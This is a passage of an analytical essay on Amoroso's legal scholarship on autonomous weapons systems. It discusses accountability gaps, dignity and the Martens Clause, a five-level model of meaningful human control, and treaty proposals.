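Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, made an influential proposal of this sort in *War Torts* (Crootof 2016). She accepts that an AWS might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that no one would then be criminally liable. Modern tort law, which makes people pay for wrongful harm, grew partly in response to industrial accidents. *War Torts* proposes an equivalent for armed conflict, under which states would be responsible for serious violations of humanitarian law.

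Amoroso also examines corporate and product liability. Product liability makes a producer pay for a defect, but the weapon that hit the school had no obvious defect, since it found a radar and attacked it. The case against the manufacturer in the hospital example, who lied about the test results, is much stronger. No-fault liability requires no proof of a defect or blame, and international law already applies it to damage by space objects. Pacholska points out that there is no general equivalent for the other things that states own.

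A no-fault scheme would be considerably better for the parents than the current system. The Lieber Institute article notes that states are often immune from civil suits, and that the weapon's design and training data may be classified. States sometimes pay after a mistaken strike, but commonly as a gesture, without admitting that they owed anything.

Amoroso holds that such payments, though welcome, cannot replace the punishment of individuals. In 2017 he and Tamburrini argued that criminal law deters international crimes and gives offenders what they deserve in a way that state responsibility cannot. They quoted the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that international crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". A wealthy state might treat compensation as part of the weapon's price, while the people who took the risk kept their posts. This argument is persuasive for the manufacturer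 who falsified the tests and the captain who gambled, but much less so for the captain who honestly and reasonably believed that the hillside would stay empty. Punishing that captain would be unjust, and compensation may be all the law can fairly offer.

### Are the gaps inevitable, and do they matter?

Amoroso calls accountability gaps inevitable. He and Tamburrini also treat them as a legal objection to autonomous weapons systems, because individual criminal responsibility is one of the foundations of modern international law. Both claims have been disputed.

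McFarland (2020), in *Accountability*, a chapter of a book on AWS and the law of armed conflict, denies that autonomy would create a gap large enough to rob the law of its normative power. McFarland expects state responsibility to work much as before, although it is unlikely to restrain violations sufficiently, and sees value in weapons reviews for holding people to account before anything goes wrong. This is a narrow claim, because the law could keep its authority even if the deaths at the school went unpunished.

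Kevin Jon Heller, a professor in Copenhagen who also advises the ICC prosecutor on war crimes, accepts that AWS will leave gaps in responsibility, but argues that these count against the weapons only if they are larger than the gaps human soldiers already leave. A bombardier commits no war crime if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a suburb, and neither does a soldier who destroys an ambulance because he genuinely believes it is a tank, even if that belief is grossly negligent. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. When a crewed American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the charity alleged a grave violation of humanitarian law. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* recounts that the US investigation instead blamed human errors, compounded by failures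 of process and equipment.

Heller also thinks that having many people involved can make accountability easier, since only one of them needs to be guilty. Suppose an AWS mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of officers. The soldier who activated it did not know of the flaw, but the programmer did, so in Heller's view a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This example is doubtful because a person normally aids a crime that somebody else commits, and the soldier committed none. At the ICC, a helper must also act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which a careless programmer does not do.

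Heller's argument about repetition is stronger. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance, so an attack on a second school would be harder to excuse than the first. Heller also answers Amoroso on superior responsibility. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, that prosecutors need not identify the subordinates who committed the crimes if they can show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. But this ruling doesn't help prosecutors when nobody is guilty of the underlying crime.

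Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of accountability. If prosecutions matter because they deter future crimes, Heller is right to ask whether AWS would leave more deaths unpunished than soldiers do, and critics have not shown that they would. Amoroso and Tamburrini, however, regard accountability as a moral duty that commanders and operators owe for their own actions. A commander does not meet that duty by pointing out that other people's mistakes also go unpunished. AWS also limit what investigators can learn. After a pilot bombs a school, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and believed, and may find that the "mistake" was a lie. After the AWS strike, they can question the captain only about the launch, because nobody formed any belief about the school.

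Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, replied to Heller in 2025 in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She agrees that the existing accountability gap is real but does not accept that it is natural. She attributes it partly to laws that focus on intended harm and partly to a lack of political will. She also doubts that anyone can neatly compare human with machine error, because good statistics on human targeting mistakes are lacking and people and software increasingly choose targets together. If a rushed officer approves a bad recommendation from a model trained on badly labelled data, it makes little sense to ask whether the error was human.

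Bo wants lawyers to rethink the basic elements of a war crime for such systems. Courts may have to decide who "launches" an attack when software takes part in it, and pay more attention to people who fail to supervise or stop a weapon. She expects the mental element to shift from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, which would bring back something close to the *dolus eventualis* that the ICC has excluded. She also warns against blaming the person closest to the weapon. Studies of aviation found that responsibility stayed with pilots even as automatic systems took over more of the flying. Her account is still a forecast, since she knew of no prosecution for a war crime involving an AWS or another AI-enabled targeting system.

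Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends the comparison on empirical grounds, citing psychological research and data on how accurately soldiers shoot. He accepts that a state wishing to use an AWS must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. The essay does not discuss Bo's proposals for criminal law, so it leaves her argument that the gap is a choice largely unanswered.

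Amoroso's word "inevitable" needs qualifying. Some gap will remain under any criminal law that does not punish honest accidents, and few people would want a law that did. But states could close much of the gap that protects reckless captains and dishonest manufacturers by amending the Rome Statute or prosecuting under their own laws. No rule of humanitarian law prohibits a weapon merely because its accidents are hard to punish. To get from the gap to a legal limit on AWS, Amoroso has to show that the principle of individual responsibility also obliges states to organise attacks so that some person remains answerable for them.

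## Human control as a legal duty, and how much of it is required

Amoroso objects to letting a weapon choose which soldiers to kill, because nobody would have decided that those particular people should die. He would still object even if the weapon obeyed the targeting rules perfectly and states closed every gap in the law of responsibility. He devotes the fourth chapter to this kind of objection, which better engineering cannot remove.

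### Dignity and the Martens Clause

Robert Sparrow argues that people owe one another recognition as persons even in war, and that any decision to kill must respect this. A soldier who shoots an enemy has at least made a decision about another human being, but Sparrow thinks that when an AWS selects the target, in a fundamental sense nobody has made one. Amoroso and Tamburrini add in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) that the target then cannot appeal to a humanity shared with the attacker. In the book's chapter headings, Amoroso separates this harm to the people under attack from a "human agency removal" problem, which seems to concern the missing moral agent on the attacking side.

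The objection can bind states only if it has a basis in law, and Amoroso finds one in the principle of human dignity, which appears in the preamble to the UN Charter and in several human rights treaties. According to the published review, he also draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody may treat a person as a mere object. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this idea in 2006 when it struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The judgment supports Amoroso only in part, because a human would have given that order and the court accepted that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate their dignity.

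The reviewer writes that the European Convention on Human Rights contains an explicit rule on dignity, probably because a "not" is missing from the sentence. No article of the Convention mentions dignity, although the European Court of Human Rights refers to it in its judgments.

Amoroso's other legal basis is the Martens Clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty on land warfare. The modern version, in the First Additional Protocol, protects civilians and combatants in cases that no specific rule covers. It bases this protection on custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which the review dates to 1966, the International Court of Justice called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology".

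Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can itself prohibit a weapon or only guide the interpretation of other rules. Amoroso gives it considerable weight, and looks for evidence of the public conscience in the positions of states, international organisations, civil society and companies. Such a survey can show that many people are uneasy about machines that kill, but it is less clear which rule follows from that unease, since governments that agree on human responsibility still disagree about what it requires. Dignity is therefore easier to defend as a guide to interpreting existing rules than as the basis for a separate prohibition.

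In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2018), the philosopher Susanne Burri denies that a targeting decision is morally flawed simply because a machine made it. She examines four arguments that it is, finds none of them convincing, and offers a reason to develop the technology further. She compares the machine to a lion, which does nothing inconsiderate when it hunts its prey. As *A case for “killer robots”* explains, she also avoids the question of whether moral judgement can be reduced to rules. The machine need not be a sophisticated moral thinker if people use it only within limits set by their own moral reasoning.

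Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that Burri reduces a decision about life and death to checking whether the target is legitimate. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is washing in a river, but may also decide not to. A machine that correctly classified the bather as a combatant would have nothing left to decide. They cite the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who holds that even lawful killing remains "a truly existential choice" that soldiers must justify to their own consciences.

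The lion is a poor comparison, because nobody sends it to hunt. People launch an AWS, so any disrespect is theirs. But this reply also has a difficulty, because a gunner who shells a map reference doesn't know who will die either, and few people think that dignity forbids artillery. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid ruling out artillery by requiring only that each life-or-death decision be traceable to a human intention, and they accept that some limited autonomous targeting meets this test. In practice, their position is fairly close to Burri's, but the two sides still disagree about how long a commander's decision at launch can count as a decision about the people whom the weapon later finds.

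### Three roles for people

The British organisation Article 36 began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" (MHC) in 2013. Many governments took an interest, partly because the phrase was vague enough to suit different positions. To make it more specific, Amoroso and Tamburrini derive a role for people from each of the main objections to AWS.

The duty of precaution requires someone to act as a fail-safe. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest calling this requirement the "Petrov condition", after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

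Closing the accountability gap requires a person who can fairly bear criminal responsibility. Burri thinks a conscientious commander can be that person by using AWS only where the conditions for permissible killing clearly hold. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the commander may be unable to tell whether they hold. They use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a commander controls an outcome if some available order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in those situations without the order. The captain who sent a weapon to the empty hillside expected the radar to be standing alone. Once the enemy had towed the radar to the school, the situation was no longer relevantly similar to the one the captain expected, so the order no longer gave the captain control over the result.

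Dignity requires a moral agent, a person rather than a machine, to make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including the lives of combatants.

Amoroso and Tamburrini insist that human control must always fulfil all three roles. Someone who can only press a stop button is a fail-safe, but has not necessarily decided that anyone should die. Some of the roles have firmer legal foundations than others. The fail-safe role rests on treaty text, while the moral agent role depends on a contested reading of dignity and the Martens Clause. For the second role, accountability, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that international criminal law cannot function if nobody is left to punish. That is a good reason for states to keep someone answerable, but it does not amount to an existing legal obligation.

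### Levels of control and bridge rules

Several governments and organisations have proposed a single standard of control for every weapon. The Dutch government's approach places human control at the planning stage. This can work when commanders know the targets in advance, but it leaves a weapon unsupervised while it searches for new ones. A rule that a person must choose every target would protect civilians better but would outlaw missile shields that hardly anyone objects to. Human supervisors can't keep up with very fast machines, so requiring supervision of every weapon also falls short, though it looks like a sensible compromise. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, also gets worse when a person's only job is to override the machine's choices.

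The model that Amoroso and Tamburrini published in 2021 therefore varies the level of control. They adapted its five levels from a scale by Noel Sharkey:

- **L1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- **L3:** a program selects the target, but a person must approve it before the attack.
- **L4:** a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
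- **L5:** a program selects and attacks targets within a mission that people defined beforehand, with no further human involvement.

"Bridge rules" of the form "if this, then that" determine which of these levels applies to a particular use of a weapon. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for (attack or defence, planned or emerging targets, people or objects), where it will operate and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently predictable setting, a person must supervise it with the power to override its choices (L4).

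L1 or L2 applies by default. States may agree on exceptions, and Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest some. L3 could be enough for targets that people chose in advance, since an operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It could also be enough for attacks on people, or on vehicles and buildings with people inside, in deserts or on the high seas where there are no civilians. L4 might be enough for purely defensive weapons that fire only at objects. In the 2019 version, they considered L4 for all purely defensive weapons, so the later wording closes a possible loophole for guns that defend a position by shooting people.

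A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is less predictable, which counts in favour of L1 or L2. L5 is unacceptable unless the time and area are so tightly limited that every targeting decision can still be traced to a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini give no figures for these limits.

### Four weapons under the model

Iron Dome fits the L4 exception because it shoots at incoming rockets and shells. Its operators supervise it and can intervene, but need not approve each shot.

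The Super aEgis II sentry gun needs L3 human control because it targets people in a demilitarised zone without civilians. Before it fires, someone has to look at the person in its sights and check whether that person is surrendering or wounded. The gun's semi-autonomous mode, which South Korea reportedly uses, meets this standard, but its fully autonomous mode does not.

The Harpy NG is an offensive weapon that loiters and pursues emerging targets, which are the features that worry Amoroso and Tamburrini most. The default therefore applies, and the Harpy NG can't satisfy it because it needs no human input after launch. Under a treaty along these lines, the captain in the school example would have broken the law by launching it, wherever the radar ended up.

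Brimstone's level depends on how its operators use it. Locking the missile on to a tank is L1. So is firing a salvo at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person has chosen the whole group. In another mode, the missile searches a "kill box", an area the operator has marked out. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case. The missile cannot loiter, so nobody would fire it without good reason to expect a target in the box. They still advise against an exception, because the missile appears to make the final choice.

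They support this advice with the history of the Brimstone missile. An early version that had only the autonomous mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let people select targets with a laser. This is good evidence of caution about a war fought among civilians, but weaker evidence that the air force objected to the autonomous mode in general.

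### Training, design and the limits of human control

A right to approve or veto does little good if the person who holds it can't judge what the machine proposes. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add duties about training and design. Soldiers must learn where a weapon tends to fail, including when it encounters an enemy's autonomous systems, and must practise using it while still exercising their own judgement. As an example of automation bias, Amoroso and Tamburrini cite accidents in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

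Designers have to make weapons systems interpretable and explainable. Interpretability means that operators receive information in a form they can understand, so that they do more than press "fire" when a computer tells them to. Explainability means that the system can show why it proposed a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly met neither requirement, and concluded that weapons which fail them are incompatible with meaningful human control. They would consider special rules for defences that must react in a split second, such as a display that uses colour to show how certain the system is about each incoming object. The requirements are demanding for other weapons, because a plausible explanation helps an operator only if it reflects what produced the choice.

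*La insuficiencia estructural del control humano significativo en armas autónomas* (2025) argues that meaningful human control, as currently formulated, cannot guarantee ethical conduct in automated war because algorithms are opaque, their behaviour is unpredictable and responsibility becomes diluted. These problems are structural, so adding another human operator would not fix them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini partly answer the objection, since their design duties exclude weapons that are too opaque and their bridge rules require more control over unpredictable ones. But the objection also applies to L2, which they count as one of the higher levels. An L2 officer given forty suggested targets an hour has ninety seconds for each and sees only what the program presents. The officer formally chooses every target but may not understand any of them. Because the five levels are defined by who makes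 the choice, a treaty would also need standards for time, workload and independent information to rule out this case. The training and design duties only partly supply those standards.

### What the law requires and what a treaty should add

Amoroso treats only part of the model as existing law. In the 2025 chapter, Amoroso derives a more modest set of duties from weapons review and the targeting rules, with a human fail-safe as the minimum. Other elements, such as a ban on AWS that target people, would require a treaty. This is slightly inconsistent with the book's use of the Martens Clause, because much of that ban would be unnecessary if the clause had already turned the dignity argument into law.

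The best-known treaty proposal, the ICRC's, has two tiers. The ICRC (2026) restated in March that states should prohibit AWS that target people and AWS whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. All other AWS would face limits on their targets, on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on the situations in which armed forces may use them. People would also have to supervise these systems and be able to switch them off in time.

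| Situation | Existing law, as Amoroso reads it | ICRC proposal | Amoroso and Tamburrini's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon that targets people | No separate ban | Ban if the weapon is autonomous | L1 or L2, with L3 possible where there are no civilians |
| Emerging targets at sea or in a desert | Lawful in principle if civilians are absent or clearly separate and someone can stop the weapon | Lawful within the limits, against objects only | L1 or L2, with L3 possible |
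| Attack in a city | People make the critical decisions during planning, and someone can stop the weapon | No AWS where civilians are present | L1 or L2, with L3 possible for targets chosen in advance |
| Case that states did not foresee | General rules apply | General limits apply | L1 or L2 |

The last row shows the difference that Amoroso and Tamburrini stress most. The ICRC's proposal would permit a new weapon that falls under neither ban, within the general limits, whereas theirs would require L1 or L2 until states agree otherwise. As Amoroso reads existing law, a Harpy NG with a working radio link could hunt a warship's radar far from civilian shipping, with an operator ready to call it off. This is L4, which the 2021 model reserves for defence against objects.

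Their model allows L3 in some places, but it is not much more lenient than the ICRC's on weapons that target people. An L3 weapon can't fire without human approval, so it isn't autonomous under the functional test, and the ICRC's ban need not cover it.

Under the strict default, even Iron Dome would need an agreed exception, and a government that depends on missile defence is unlikely to sign before it has one. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the chance to negotiate exceptions will reassure such governments. It might, but states would also have to bargain over each exception.

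The treaty Amoroso and Tamburrini propose would begin with a general requirement of meaningful human control (MHC), followed by parts on control in use, training and design. States would tell one another about any exception they wanted, justify it and accept verification. Switzerland proposed a less ambitious approach that relies on strict national weapons reviews, and many military powers liked it. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that governments can change their own criteria. The 2012 American directive set limits quite close to the ones they propose, but it let senior officials override those limits, so a weapon that failed review one year could pass the next.

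The May 2025 version of the GGE chair's rolling text is closer to what Amoroso wants but leaves out the most difficult part. It calls for "contextually appropriate human judgment and control" and lists supporting measures such as predictable and traceable effects, automatic deactivation and oversight of systems that learn. It does not explicitly ban AWS that target people. Amoroso points out that it also does not specify whether a person must plan the attack, supervise it, hold a veto or approve every target. He proposes settling this with the model's three questions about what a weapon does, where and how. An AWS that looks for civilians taking part in urban fighting would then need much tighter control than one that intercepts missiles over a desert.

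Amoroso counted 127 states in favour of a binding instrument in 2025 and 12 openly against, including the United States, Russia, Israel and India. He feared a repeat of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Of the 138 states that initially supported that treaty, only about half have ratified it, and none of those is a nuclear power. The Geneva conference of November 2026 did little to ease this worry. Ziegler reports that it produced no specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

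As a second-best strategy, Amoroso suggests that states write similar rules into their military manuals. International courts treat manuals as evidence of customary law, so enough matching manuals could help create binding rules without a treaty. In 2025 only the American manual had specific provisions on AWS, but Italy and the United Kingdom were revising theirs. This route avoids the veto in Geneva, but it lets the states with the most advanced weapons write the first drafts, and their manuals could just as easily converge on permissive rules.

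### Reception

Two academic reviews praise the book. The chapter-by-chapter review calls it an outstanding contribution and reads its central message as being that no single solution will fit every AWS. The reviewer would have liked more on networks of weapons that interact with one another and on American, Chinese and Russian military projects, but recognises that most of these projects are secret. Aziz Tuffi Saliba and Lutiana Barbosa compare AWS to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which floods the house because the apprentice can't stop it. They call Amoroso's model of human control "compelling". Their praise is not fully independent, because Saliba supervised Barbosa's doctoral thesis and Amoroso co-supervised it.

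A later Dutch doctoral thesis discusses the model from the 2021 article, with its three roles, bridge rules and five levels, among recent attempts to put MHC into practice. But the thesis keeps a definition from Dutch government advisers, under which an AWS is a weapon whose attack nobody can stop after launch. A weapon under L4 supervision would not be autonomous under that definition.
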